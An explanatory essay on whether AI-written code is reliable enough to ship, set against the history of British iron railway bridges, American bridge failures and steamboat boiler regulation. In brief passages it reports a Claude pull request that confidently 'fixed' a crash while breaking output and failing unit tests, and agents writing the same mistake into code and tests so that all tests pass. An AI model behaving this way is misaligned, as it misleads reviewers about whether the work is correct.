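# Is AI-written software reliable enough to ship? How engineers came to trust new ways of building

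## What it means to trust a new way of building

AI-written code is code that a language model produced, even if a person edited it afterwards. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, much of it computer code, to continue or answer what a user types. The earliest AI coding tools completed a line or two while a programmer worked. Programmers now commonly use coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run programs and tests, and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. Shipping software means releasing it to the people or systems that will depend on it. Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, reports that nearly all software teams now ship some AI-written code and that their checking has not kept pace.

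Programmers disagree about whether AI-written code is reliable enough to ship. One camp argues from practice that if competent engineers use it every day and the results work, there seems to be little left to dispute. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* that Boris Cherny, who heads the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, told a conference in June 2026 that he had not written a line of code by hand for about eight months. He added that Anthropic's largest customers were moving the same way. *Programming Is Real Engineering, And AI Proves It* draws a larger conclusion from this kind of success, arguing that software engineering became the first discipline able to run AI at large scale because its engineers had already built such good checks.

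The other camp answers that bridge building was also routine in the decades when bridges were falling down. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer recalls that vendors have promised automatic programming since COBOL in the 1960s. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) insists that a program is useful only if it is correct or very close to correct. Some people who took up agents have also had second thoughts, including a senior engineer who told Newport that features he had generated with Claude Code crashed his company's product (*On AI Coding and Its Discontents*).

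The camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted on his blog in September, Cherny said that production code, the code real users depend on, should meet a higher standard when Claude writes it than when a person does. He listed the guardrails Anthropic uses, including daily fuzz testing, which runs a program on large numbers of random or mutated inputs to see whether it crashes or hangs. *Programming Is Real Engineering* likewise concedes that an agent without such checks soon goes wrong. The camps disagree about how far the checks can be relied on.

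Much of the disagreement also comes from confusing three questions: how widely builders use a method, whether what they build with it is reliable, and whether anyone can tell. A survey measures use. Use is also some evidence of reliability, since people tend to drop a tool they see fail on the first day. But they do so only when failures come soon and affect the person who chose the tool. A fault that appears once in five years, or that harms a customer and not the programmer, hardly slows adoption. A method that halves the cost of building can also spread despite well-known faults.

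Software can also be reliable without anyone knowing that it is. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that a system that never fails is not necessarily dependable. He compares it to a download from an unknown website, which nobody should call safe merely because it happens to contain no virus. To depend on something rationally, one needs evidence beforehand. AI has made some of the old evidence worthless. A long history of changes, good documentation and thorough tests used to indicate that someone had taken care over a project. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) writes that he can now produce all of these in half an hour, and that he cannot tell by looking whether the result is as good as a careful project, even when it is his own.

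### From request to release

If a clinic wants patients to be able to cancel appointments online, somebody first has to write a specification, a statement of what the program must do that others can check it against. The specification has to cover how late a patient may cancel, who gets the free slot, and what happens if two people claim it in the same second. People seldom write all of this down, and an agent given a one-line request guesses the rest. Meyer regards instructing an AI as a form of requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a program should do, which he ranks among the hardest parts of the field.

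Even a request that looks exact can leave gaps. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, rejects the comparison that advocates of AI coding often make with the arrival of high-level languages such as C, which spared programmers from writing machine instructions. A compiler, the program that translates C into those instructions, has to preserve the meaning of what the programmer wrote, and a language model gives no such guarantee. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate into Python a tiny C function that adds one to a whole number. All three gave the obvious answer and missed a difference between the languages. C leaves the result undefined once the number passes the largest value its type can hold, whereas Python produces a larger number. Whether this matters depends on what the C programmer intended. Newer models may well flag the problem, but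 they can't look up what the programmer intended if nobody recorded it.

The code and the tests come next. A test runs the program on a chosen input, and whatever decides whether the output is right is called a test oracle. For the clinic, a test might cancel an appointment and then check that its slot is listed as free. A coding agent can now write both the code and the tests, run them, read the error messages and try again until every test passes. *Programming Is Real Engineering* compares this to bowling with bumpers, where the ball bounces from side to side but still reaches the pins. But the tests have to check for the right behavior. An agent that misread the request may write the same mistake into both the code and the tests, so that every test passes even though the program does the wrong thing.

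The author of a change submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared copy of the program. In code review, a person or program other than the author examines the proposal before it is merged. Trail of Bits describes a pull request that shows why this review matters. A user of the firm's plagiarism detector ran into a crash and asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function, rewrote it and submitted a long and confident pull request. The crash stopped, so a reviewer who checked only for that would have merged the change. But the actual reviewer found that the tool now produced empty output and failed its unit tests, which exercise small parts of a program separately. The real cause was in the user's own files, two of which had names that differed only in a capital letter.

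After the merge, the team releases the new version. Careful teams often use a staged release, in which they give the change to a small share of users first, then widen or withdraw it depending on what they observe. The team monitors the program for as long as it runs, and the findings become the next round of requests.

Agents now work at nearly every stage of this path. Cherny described waking up to pull requests in which Claude had come up with the idea, written the code and included screenshots of the result. At Anthropic, other Claude instances review pull requests and, in his words, catch "pretty much every bug" before a human approves them. Lichtenberg notes that "pretty much" is an important qualification. Daws (2026) reported in August, in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, that manual checks still determine what reaches production across the industry. But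 Ankit Jain, cited by Fowler (2026) in *Fragments*, argues that people should stop both writing and reviewing code, because reviewers could not keep up even when humans wrote it.

The volume of code puts pressure on that last human check. Willison points out that the whole process developed around programmers writing a few hundred lines a day, and asks what else breaks when a programmer goes from 200 lines a day to 2,000. He admits that he no longer reads every line his agents write, even for production. He worries about the "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of a risky habit because nothing has gone wrong yet.

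### How reliable is reliable enough

Reliability is the probability that a system does what people require of it for a stated time under stated conditions. John Downer, who studies how regulators assess aircraft and nuclear reactors, explains in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that it is hard to measure. It is the absence of failure, and it depends on both the circumstances of use and the point at which one decides that a system has failed. Software doesn't wear out as a valve does. A fault is present from the day someone introduces it, but causes a failure only when some input or condition reaches it. A program's reliability therefore depends as much on how people use it as on its code.

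In a hypothetical example, two programs each fail once in a thousand uses. One is a short script that an agent wrote to rename someone's holiday photographs, and the other controls a radiotherapy machine, which directs radiation at a tumour. The script's owner runs it weekly and can expect a failure about every nineteen years. The machine treats thirty patients a day, so its operators can expect a failure about every seven working weeks.

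These failures differ far more in their consequences than in their frequency. The owner of the photographs sees the wrong names at once and, if the script worked on copies, can delete them and start again. Nobody can take back a dose of radiation, and the patient may learn of the error only when the injury appears. How reliable software needs to be therefore depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone could undo it.

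How reliable software must be can vary within a single program. In Jackson's account, a dependable radiotherapy system may be out of service at times, but it must never overdose a patient or record the wrong dose. An online shop may return bad search results but must not bill the wrong amount. Jackson also wants engineers to state such requirements in terms of the world rather than the machine. Requiring that the patient receive no excessive dose is a stronger demand than requiring that the software compute the beam settings correctly. How critical a program is can also change with its use. A spreadsheet becomes critical once a hospital uses it to calculate doses, and the photograph script becomes more serious if it overwrites the only copies.

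*Programming Is Real Engineering* offers a reason to set the bar lower for software than for buildings. If a builder could put up a hotel for $2.82, walk through it, and replace it with a better one for $3.17, builders would plan less and experiment more. Programmers can do roughly that. The argument works well for the photograph script and for much of what an online shop does. But it covers only the cost of replacing the program. If a fault leaks credit card numbers, restoring yesterday's version takes minutes but does not undo the leak.

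Many programmers already apply a rule of this kind. Willison is happy with vibe coding, which means using AI-written code without ever looking at it, for personal tools whose bugs hurt only their owner, but he calls it "grossly irresponsible" in software for other people. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) allows three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: a proof of concept, personal software, and a cyberattack, where the risk falls on the victim rather than the attacker.

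### Four grounds for trust

Engineers have trusted methods of building for four reasons: a theory that predicts failure, tests, a record of use, and someone who is accountable for the result. They seldom have all four when a method is new. For any method, in any period, one can ask which of the four its users had when they began to rely on it.

Before construction, an engineer can use a theory that predicts failure to calculate the load at which a part should give way. The engineer then allows only a much smaller load, and the ratio between the two is the factor of safety. This works well where behaviour is continuous, so a sound beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine. Programs lack this continuity, and Jackson notes that success on one input is no evidence of success on another, similar input.

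Mathematical proof, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined in his book *Mechanizing Proof*, is the nearest thing software has to structural theory. Hamilton (2002), in *Shelves of Technical Books*, summarises the procedure, in which someone writes a mathematical statement of what the program should do, represents the program itself in mathematics, and tries to deduce that the program satisfies the statement. Even if the deduction is flawless, the program can still fail, because the statement may omit something needed for safety, or the physical computer may not behave as its model does.

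Engineers can test how a system behaves instead of calculating it. But they must judge whether a test resembles real service in every respect that matters, without a complete list of those respects. Downer calls this the problem of relevance. To find out whether a jet engine can survive bird strikes, engineers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They avoid thawed birds, which have lost moisture, but specialists still argue over the type, number and speed of the birds. Software is harder to test in one way, because a whole system can be in so many states that tests reach only a tiny share of them. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* uses the term "rational accidents" for failures that come from reasonable but mistaken beliefs about a system, such as failures caused by a combination of circumstances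 nobody thought to test.

A service record largely avoids the problem of relevance because it comes from actual use. Engineers judge infantry rifles by how often the rifles have failed, assuming that manufacture and use will stay the same. Downer argues that aviation regulators, despite their formal calculations, do much the same with airliners. They look at how earlier models performed and check that the changes in the new one are small, because a service record applies to a new design only as far as that design resembles the old one.

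Willison has come to value a record of use above tests and documentation. He would rather have a program that its maker has used every day for two weeks than one an agent has just written, and he expects a large company to want software that other large companies have run for six months. With AI-written code, it is less clear what a good record applies to, because each program is new and AI companies replace their models every few months. A year of good results from one model on simple websites is weak evidence about its successor's work on a payment system. The checks around the model change more slowly, so a team might reasonably build up a record for those.

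Having someone who answers for the result is a different kind of ground for trust. It works indirectly, because a person who signs for a beam has something to lose and so has a reason to insist on calculation, testing and a record. When Willison worked in large organisations, he used other teams' software without reading the code because those teams had reputations to protect. Claude Code, he writes, has no professional reputation and cannot take accountability for what it has done. *Vibe engineering* (Willison, 2025) had already distinguished professional from careless use of AI by whether the user stays accountable for the software. Hamilton's notes on MacKenzie add that authority was always a weak basis for trust in computing, which lacked an established profession like the one responsible for bridges.

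One proposal is to divide software work the way builders divide theirs. The welder on a bridge does not decide where the load-bearing members go, and Meiklejohn (2026), in *Software Engineering Is Becoming Civil Engineering*, describes the structural engineer's task as designing a bridge that a competent welder cannot bring down. In software, the engineer would answer for the design and its limits while other people or agents wrote the code. The engineer would need to understand the program well, and Ewerlöf argues that nobody can own a program while leaving the understanding of it to AI. Agents also make that understanding easier to lose. Programmers who wanted to change a colleague's code once had to read it and ask questions, but Ronacher (2026) warns in *The Tower Keeps Rising* that agents can keep building after the shared understanding has collapsed. An engineer who no longer understands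 the program can still accept responsibility for it and take the blame when it fails, but that gives users very little reason to expect it to work.

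## Iron railway bridges, 1840s to 1890s

British engineers had good reasons to trust iron when they began using it for railway bridges. Iron arches and mill beams had stood for decades, foundries tested sample bars, and famous engineers put their names to the bridges. But nobody knew much about how a long iron beam behaves when a heavy train crosses it at speed.

Most of the early beams were cast iron, made by pouring molten metal into a mould. Cast iron contains a good deal of carbon, much of which forms tiny flakes of graphite as the metal sets. The flakes have almost no strength, so they act like small cracks. A cast-iron column can carry a great weight because the load presses the cracks shut, but pulling on the metal opens them, and once a crack starts to spread the piece snaps with little warning. Wrought iron, which contains very little carbon, cost more, but it resists pulling well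 and stretches before it breaks.

An arch suits cast iron because the load squeezes the metal. A straight beam is harder, because sagging shortens its top edge and stretches its bottom edge, and cast iron is weak in tension. For wide rivers, engineers turned to the trussed girder. They bolted several castings end to end and added wrought-iron tie bars, which sloped up at the ends to anchorages above the beam. They expected the bars to take the tension and hold up the middle of the girder, much as chains hold up a suspension bridge. But the bars were anchored to the girder itself, so when it bent, the anchorages moved with it and the bars relieved it of very little load.

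Engineers had used trussed girders since 1831, and railway companies had replaced some that failed without anyone being hurt. In the spring of 1847 the Institution of Civil Engineers discussed one that had broken in a Manchester mill. William Fairbairn, an engineer who made and tested ironwork, argued that the tie bars had weakened the casting. Robert Stephenson, who had used such girders, and several colleagues instead blamed badly placed bars and a mistake in the calculations. A month later Stephenson's trussed-girder bridge over the River Dee collapsed.

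### The Dee Bridge, 1847

The bridge, at Chester, had three spans of 98 feet. Each girder was made of three castings with tie bars along them, and each track ran between two girders. The timbers under the rails pressed on one side of each girder, so a passing train twisted the girder as well as bending it. Before construction, the foundry had tested the girders only under stationary loads that didn't twist them, and had measured a sag of up to 2.5 inches. According to Penn State's *Dee Bridge Collapse*, painters working under the finished bridge measured a sag of 3 to 5 inches as passenger trains crossed, and Stephenson's staff apparently never heard how large it was.

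General Charles Pasley, the government's inspector of railways, approved the Dee bridge in October 1846. The law let him inspect finished work, but gave him no right to examine plans before a company built. He later told the inquest that he had compared the bridge with a similar one at York. The York bridge had stood, and the Dee girders were deeper in proportion, so he expected them to stand too. Aviation regulators similarly compare a new airliner with its predecessors. But nobody had told Pasley that one of the Dee girders had already cracked through its bottom flange, the plate along its lower edge, and that Stephenson had replaced it.

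In May 1847 a fire brought down an iron railway bridge with a timber deck at Hanwell, west of London. Stephenson wanted to protect the oak beams at Chester from fire, so on 24 May workers covered them with stone ballast, which added to the load on the girders. Six trains crossed that day without signs of trouble, according to an accident report quoted in Mirli Books' *Brunel's GWR skew bridge at Hanwell III disaster*.

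That evening a local train reached the third span. According to the official summary that the University of Liverpool reproduces, the driver felt the rails sink when he was about fifty feet from the end of the bridge. He put on full steam and got the engine across, but the carriages fell 36 feet into the river, and five people died. The outer girder had broken, while the one on the other side of the track remained whole.

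Stephenson told the investigators that the train had left the rails and struck the girder sideways. Joseph Locke, another leading railway engineer, supported him. In evidence read to Parliament and recorded in Hansard's *Railway Accidents*, Locke said the fragments proved that the girder had been struck from the side and ruled out pressure from above.

The official investigators, Captain Lintorn Simmons and James Walker, disagreed with Stephenson. Simmons was a 26-year-old railway inspector, and Walker was a former president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. Simmons ran trains over the part of the bridge that still stood and measured how far the girders bent and twisted. The two men concluded that the tie bars were almost useless and that the cast iron was too weak without them. They believed that trains had repeatedly loaded the girder close to its breaking weight and gradually weakened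 it, that the ballast had added to the strain, and that the last train had broken it. Eyewitnesses also saw the girder break while the engine was still on the rails, which is hard to reconcile with Stephenson's account.

The jury sided with Simmons and Walker. Petroski (2007), an engineer who wrote widely about structural failures, quotes their verdict that no girder bridge of "so brittle and treacherous a metal" was safe for fast or passenger trains, even with wrought-iron rods. The jurors also feared that a hundred or so similar bridges were unsafe.

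Later engineers have revised the explanation. *The Dee Railway Bridge Disaster of 1847* (An Engineer's Aspect, 2009) quotes a 1994 analysis in which Petroski judged that the tie bars, pulling off-centre, most likely squeezed the top of the girder until it buckled sideways. If he is right, the bars helped cause the collapse. Fairbairn had made a similar argument about the beam in the Manchester mill.

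### The royal commission's experiments

The government asked railway companies for details of their iron bridges, and the replies fill the three volumes of The National Archives' *Railway Commissioners Returns and Plans of Iron Bridges*. In August 1847 it also appointed a royal commission on the use of iron in railway structures. Officials argued that existing knowledge did not cover trains as heavy and fast as those now running, and that the necessary experiments were beyond any individual's means. They thought the country needed the answer at once, without waiting for further accidents to supply the data.

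Two army engineers, Henry James and Douglas Galton, did much of the testing at Portsmouth dockyard. Foundries usually judged their iron by breaking bars an inch square. James found that the thicker a casting was, the further its strength fell below the calculated figure, because thick castings had soft centres. Tests on small bars therefore overstated the strength of large girders. The commission recommended that test bars be as thick as the casting they represented.

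James and Galton also used a machine in which a revolving cam repeatedly pushed a bar down and suddenly released it. Repeated loads of a third of the breaking weight damaged the bars. Engineers normally allowed a quarter of the breaking weight, a factor of safety of four. A girder that would break under 120 tons was therefore allowed to carry 30 tons, and 40 tons applied often enough would damage it. The commission recommended a factor of six, which would lower the allowed load to 20 tons.

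To test the effect of moving loads, the two men ran a carriage along a 90-foot test track and over iron bars. In some of their 400 tests, the bars sagged up to three times as far under a fast carriage as under a stationary one. The commissioners then measured real bridges at Ewell and Godstone and found a far smaller effect. They never fully explained the difference. They advised engineers to allow for the extra sag on bridges shorter than 40 feet. If they had relied on the test track alone, they might have imposed a large, unnecessary allowance on every large bridge in the country.

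The commission did the least work on trussed girders, the type that had caused the alarm. Its only experimental data on them came from some preliminary trials by James. It urged caution but still accepted the girders, relying almost entirely on evidence from practising bridge engineers.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, engineer of the Great Western Railway, objected to all official inspection. He told the commission that inspection held back progress by applying current errors and prejudices to future designs. The history of steel partly supports him. In 1865 the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railway safety, refused to let a designer rely on steel's greater strength because it knew too little about the metal. It did not accept structural steel until 1878. But engineers were partly to blame for that delay, because the committee they set up to test steel took years and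 produced almost nothing useful.

### The Britannia Bridge

While the Dee Bridge was still new, Stephenson was working on a much harder crossing, over the Menai Strait in north-west Wales. The Admiralty rejected his plan for cast-iron arches because they would obstruct ships. Suspension bridges had a poor reputation because wind and marching soldiers could destroy their roadways, as Petroski recalls in an article for the engineering society Tau Beta Pi. Stephenson proposed wrought-iron tubes large enough for trains to run through, with clear spans of more than 400 feet. Nobody had built anything like them or had a reliable way to calculate their strength.

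He therefore had Fairbairn and Eaton Hodgkinson, an authority on the strength of iron, test model tubes before construction. The models tended to fail at the top, where the thin plates crumpled before the bottom tore. The designers settled on a rectangular tube with rows of cells along the top and bottom to stiffen it.

In *An account of the construction of the Britannia and Conway tubular bridges*, Fairbairn also describes loading a model to find how much sideways pressure from wind it could resist. He stopped at 12 tons to save the model for a final experiment, but judged that it would have carried at least 20. A load at the middle of a beam strains it twice as much as the same load spread along its length, so he counted the 20 tons as 40 tons of wind. At an assumed pressure of 50 pounds per square foot, the wind would push on the model with about 7.5 tons, which left a safety factor of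 more than five. For a full-size tube he estimated a resistance of 1,000 tons against a wind force of 280. These safety factors rested partly on judgment, because he had not loaded the model to failure.

Some doubts remained after the tests. The original plan was to hang the tubes from suspension chains during construction, and Pasley and Hodgkinson wanted to keep the chains permanently. The builders instead floated the tubes into position and raised them with hydraulic jacks, so they didn't need the chains. Simmons approved the first completed tube in March 1850.

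The same man designed the Dee and Britannia bridges within a few years of each other. The Dee bridge was a longer version of a type that he and his colleagues had used many times, and a stationary load test at the foundry seemed enough. He had no precedent for the Britannia bridge, and his team tested far more thoroughly.

As wrought iron became the usual metal for large railway bridges, Simmons proposed limiting the load on it to 5 tons per square inch. The Board of Trade included this limit in its printed requirements in 1859. Fairbairn then tested girders under repeated loading and found that 5 tons was safe and 7 tons was not, which supported the limit inspectors were already enforcing.

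### The Tay Bridge, 1879

None of these rules covered wind. Thomas Bouch's railway bridge over the Firth of Tay at Dundee opened in 1878. It was nearly two miles long, the longest in the world. Trains crossed the shipping channel inside thirteen spans known as the high girders, 88 feet above high water. Bouch had planned brick piers, but solid rock lay much deeper than the trial borings had suggested, so he switched to lighter piers, each with six cast-iron columns braced by wrought-iron struts and diagonal ties. The ties pulled on lugs, small projections cast as part of the columns, so wind from the side put cast iron in tension again.

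In October 1869 Bouch wrote to William Yolland, an inspector at the Board of Trade, to ask whether he needed to allow for wind pressure on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. Yolland replied three days later that the Board did not take it into account for such girders. *Court of Inquiry Findings*, on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages, prints both letters. Bouch later lengthened the high spans, most of them to 245 feet, which put them over the 200-foot limit in his question. Also, much of the wind passes through an open lattice, but a train inside the girders blocks it, and the piers have to resist the force on both.

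Accounts disagree on the wind pressure Bouch used for the Tay Bridge. *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages* puts it at 10 pounds per square foot, although Bouch had used 30 for a proposed bridge over the Forth in 1866. Bouch said after the accident that he had used 20. According to the Open University, the inquiry never saw his original calculations, so the question may never be settled. Even 20 pounds was low compared with French and American practice at the time, which the site's *Wind Theory* page gives as 40 to 50 pounds, and Fairbairn had assumed 50 three decades earlier.

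Major-General Hutchinson inspected the Tay Bridge for the Board of Trade over three days of good weather in February 1878. He wrote that he would like to return and watch a train cross in a high wind, but illness prevented the visit. He later told the inquiry that he had no data on wind pressure and no official rule to apply.

People noticed problems during the nineteen months the bridge carried passengers. Painters felt it shake when trains crossed. A former provost, the Scottish equivalent of a mayor, timed trains with his pocket watch, complained three times about their speed, and finally took the ferry for his northbound journeys. Henry Noble, a bricklayer whom Bouch had appointed to inspect the bridge, heard loose ties chattering and tightened about a hundred of them with packing pieces. He told Bouch about cracks in four columns but did not mention the ties.

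On the evening of 28 December 1879, a violent gale blew almost at right angles to the Tay Bridge. The high girders fell with a train inside them, killing everyone on board. Researchers know of 59 victims, although the inquiry put the number at about 75.

Henry Law, the engineer who examined the ruins for the court of inquiry, found faults throughout the piers. In his report, which the Board of Trade published with the evidence, he described bases too narrow for the height of the columns and ties set at an inefficient angle for resisting the wind. The holes in the lugs were not truly cylindrical, so the bolts pressed on a small edge of metal instead of the full surface. Some castings had walls much thicker on one side than on the other. Foundry workers had filled blowholes, the cavities that gas leaves in a casting, with a paste that hid them but added no strength. The foreman had concealed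 the paste from the manager responsible for the foundry.

In tests for the inquiry, the bracing assemblies failed at an average of about 22 tons, according to *Fatigue Theory* on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages. The design strength of the lugs was 59 tons, so a factor of safety calculated from it would have been more than twice the bridge's real one.

The court's three members were Yolland, the engineer William Barlow, and Henry Rothery, a lawyer who investigated wrecks. All three blamed the cross-bracing and its fastenings. Barlow and Yolland added that earlier gales had already strained the bridge, in a passage quoted in Shiels's *A conflict of interest at the Tay Bridge disaster inquiry* (2022). Rothery wrote separately that the bridge was "badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained" and held Bouch mainly responsible. His colleagues thought it was not the court's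 place to blame anyone. The Spectator's *The Tay Bridge Reports*, published in July 1880, sided with Rothery, arguing that a contractor would fear a report that named him far more than a general finding about bad iron. Shiels also objects that Yolland was judging a design on which he had advised.

The storm alone does not explain the collapse. Benjamin Baker, who later designed the Forth Bridge with John Fowler, examined exposed structures near the Tay and estimated that the wind pressure had not exceeded 15 pounds per square foot, according to another Open University page. The court thought that properly built and maintained piers might have survived the night, though with a smaller factor of safety than the usual four or five. Lewis and Reynolds, in *Forensic engineering a reappraisal of The Tay Bridge Disaster* (2002), point out that all the high girders fell, which suggests that either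 all of them were weak from the start or widespread flaws had seriously weakened them by then.

The Board of Trade appointed a committee to set a rule for the wind pressure engineers should design for. Its members gathered readings from observatories, asked railway companies how strong a wind had overturned carriages, and studied French standards. They recommended that engineers assume a maximum pressure of 56 pounds per square foot. They also asked for a factor of safety of four against the resulting strain, or two where only the structure's own weight kept it from overturning. Baker and Fowler used the 56-pound figure for the Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890. Parliament required the Board of Trade to inspect that bridge at every stage of construction, a power Pasley had lacked at the Dee.

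### Weak girders that stayed in service

New rules did little for existing bridges. A railway bridge at Wootton in Warwickshire, built in 1844, stood on five cast-iron girders. In 1853, six years after the Dee inquest, someone found a crack in one of them and bolted a strip of angle iron along it, which weakened the girder further. On the morning of 11 June 1861, a train loaded with coal crossed safely. The bridge collapsed when the train returned with empty wagons, killing the driver and fireman. All five girders had broken near the middle. The heavier load may have extended a crack so far that the girder then broke under the lighter one.

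Thirty years later, on 1 May 1891, a girder broke under an express from Brighton near Norwood Junction in south London. Most of the train got across, and nobody died. Hutchinson, the officer who had inspected the Tay Bridge, found a large casting defect hidden inside the metal. Even a perfect girder of that design would have fallen short of the Board of Trade's safety margins, and the railway company knew it. In December 1876 a derailed engine had broken two identical girders in the same bridge. The Board had recommended stronger replacements for the rest, but the company did nothing for more than fourteen years.

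Regulators had also made one of their warnings too narrow. After a cast-iron bridge failed at Inverythan in Scotland in 1882 and killed five passengers, the Board of Trade concentrated on girders that were bolted together in the middle or spanned more than 25 feet. The Norwood girder was in neither group, because it was a single casting and spanned exactly 25 feet.

Fowler then surveyed the Brighton company's bridges. He recommended replacing many of them, but found them no better or worse than those on similar lines. The Board of Trade asked every company to list its cast-iron bridges and learned that thousands were carrying trains. The companies gradually replaced most of them. Forty-four years had passed since the Dee jury's warning. A girder with a large hole inside it could carry trains for decades, and each safe crossing gave its owner another reason not to replace it.

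### Did a quarter of American iron bridges fail?

Computer scientists have sometimes illustrated how far bridge building has come by citing a claim that a quarter of iron truss railroad bridges failed in the 1800s. David Patterson gave this figure in a 2002 talk at a computing conference and asked what software had in place of a bridge's margin of safety. The slide, USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, cites no source for the figure.

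David McCullough gives a similar figure in *The Great Bridge*, his history of the Brooklyn Bridge. In a footnote that the blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020) reproduces, he adds that this was about one in four of those built. But he was writing about bridges in general, and he noted that highway bridges failed most often. The later version on Patterson's slide covers only iron railway trusses.

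The figure of forty probably comes from George Vose, an American engineer who campaigned for public inspection. In *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887), he wrote that at least forty bridges fell in the United States every year. He counted both road and railway bridges, of wood and iron, and didn't give the total number of bridges needed to calculate a failure rate.

A failure rate of one in four is also very unlikely. If forty failures a year were a quarter of new bridges, Americans were building only about 160 bridges a year, or 1,600 in the decade. They laid roughly 40,000 miles of railway in the 1870s, so even if all 1,600 were railway bridges, there would be only one for every 25 miles of new track. Vose himself wrote that large firms measured the bridging they had put up in miles. The comparison is also flawed because many of the bridges that fell in a given year dated from earlier decades.

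The claim that a quarter of American iron bridges failed therefore has no sound basis. Vose's estimate of forty collapses a year is more believable, but he did not publish a list, and the true number may have been higher. He complained that newspapers ignored collapses that killed no passengers. When a span of an iron railway bridge at Wilmington, Illinois, fell under empty coal cars in 1879, he found no published comment on it.

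Vose had better evidence that inspection could have prevented some disasters. The most notorious was at Ashtabula, Ohio, where an iron bridge collapsed under an express train in 1876, killing more than eighty people. According to Structure magazine, its builder, Amasa Stone, had built many successful wooden bridges to the same patented design before he tried it entirely in iron. McCullough thought that derailed wheels had probably torn the bridge floor. But the Ohio legislature's investigators, whom Vose cites, blamed faults in the original construction that a careful examination could have revealed at any time in the bridge's eleven years of service.

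Vose believed that many other bridges were still standing only because they had not yet carried a load heavy enough to break them. He described county commissioners in New England who hired a respected engineer to supervise a new iron road bridge. The engineer told them the design was unsafe and refused to take part unless they changed it. They built it anyway because it was cheap, and afterwards pointed to the standing bridge as proof that he had been wrong.

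## Steam boilers and reinforced concrete, 1830s to 1920s

Owners of steam boilers relied on a record of use, as the New England commissioners did when they pointed to their standing bridge. A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam, and one that held its pressure yesterday will usually hold it today. When it doesn't, it can wreck a ship or a factory within seconds. Boilers exploded so often in the nineteenth century that governments, insurers and engineers eventually set written standards for how strong a boiler had to be and who had to check it. Builders in reinforced concrete made a similar change around 1900, and much faster.

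James Watt ran his engines on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England designed high-pressure engines, which gave more power for less money. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on software safety, retells this history as a warning to programmers in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She argues that engines improved much faster than boilers. Engineers soon knew a great deal about how steam acted in a cylinder, but little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it.

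Boiler designers added safety devices such as the safety valve, which lets steam out when the pressure gets too high, and the fusible plug, which contains a soft metal that melts if the boiler overheats. Explosions kept increasing, however. The designers had assumed operators would be careful, but many had little training, and they could get more work out of an engine by overriding the devices. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a bill on steamboat boilers, said he had travelled widely without an accident and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

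### The steamboat laws

The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. The historian Louis Hunter later put the deaths at about 3,270 (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994).

In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed some 60 people. The Treasury then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache tested the popular explanations for explosions, sometimes by blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, as the many people who blamed explosions on hydrogen believed. Injecting cold water into very hot steam lowered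 the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further, which contradicted the theory that the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. The team also found that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, so its owner had reason to worry about weak metal as well as unusual events inside it.

Few people on the rivers read the report, because the Institute printed only 500 separate copies. It reached a wider public in 1849, when the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report that quoted it at length.

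Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no standard to apply. An inspector's only income from the job was the five dollars the boat's owner paid him for each visit, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

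In 1852 a second law set a limit of 110 psi for a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, and required inspectors to rate every other high-pressure boiler by its strength compared with that one. A boiler twice as wide, with the same plate, would be limited to 55 psi, because the pull on the plate grows with the diameter. The inspectors, who worked for a new federal agency called the Steamboat Inspection Service, had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its allowed pressure. They also licensed engineers and could put one of the safety valves beyond the crew's reach.

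Langlois and colleagues compared explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew had travelled. One person travelling one mile is a person-mile. Averaging their yearly rates gives these figures:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 to 1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839 to 1852, after the first law | 9.3 | 88 |
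| 1853 to 1860, after the second law | 2.3 | 28 |

Explosions fell by about three quarters after each law, but travel had been getting safer since the 1820s. When the economists allowed for that trend, and for the age and crowding of the boats, they found no detectable effect from the 1838 law.

Boats had improved over those years. Wrought iron replaced cast iron at the ends of the boilers, and glass tubes let engineers see the water level. The most useful change was probably the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was docked. The older pumps ran off the main shaft, so when the boat stopped, they stopped too. The fire kept burning and the water level sank. Most explosions had happened at or near docks. The share of boats with five or more owners also fell, from 24% in 1830 to 14% in 1860, and the economists suggest that boats with fewer owners got closer supervision.

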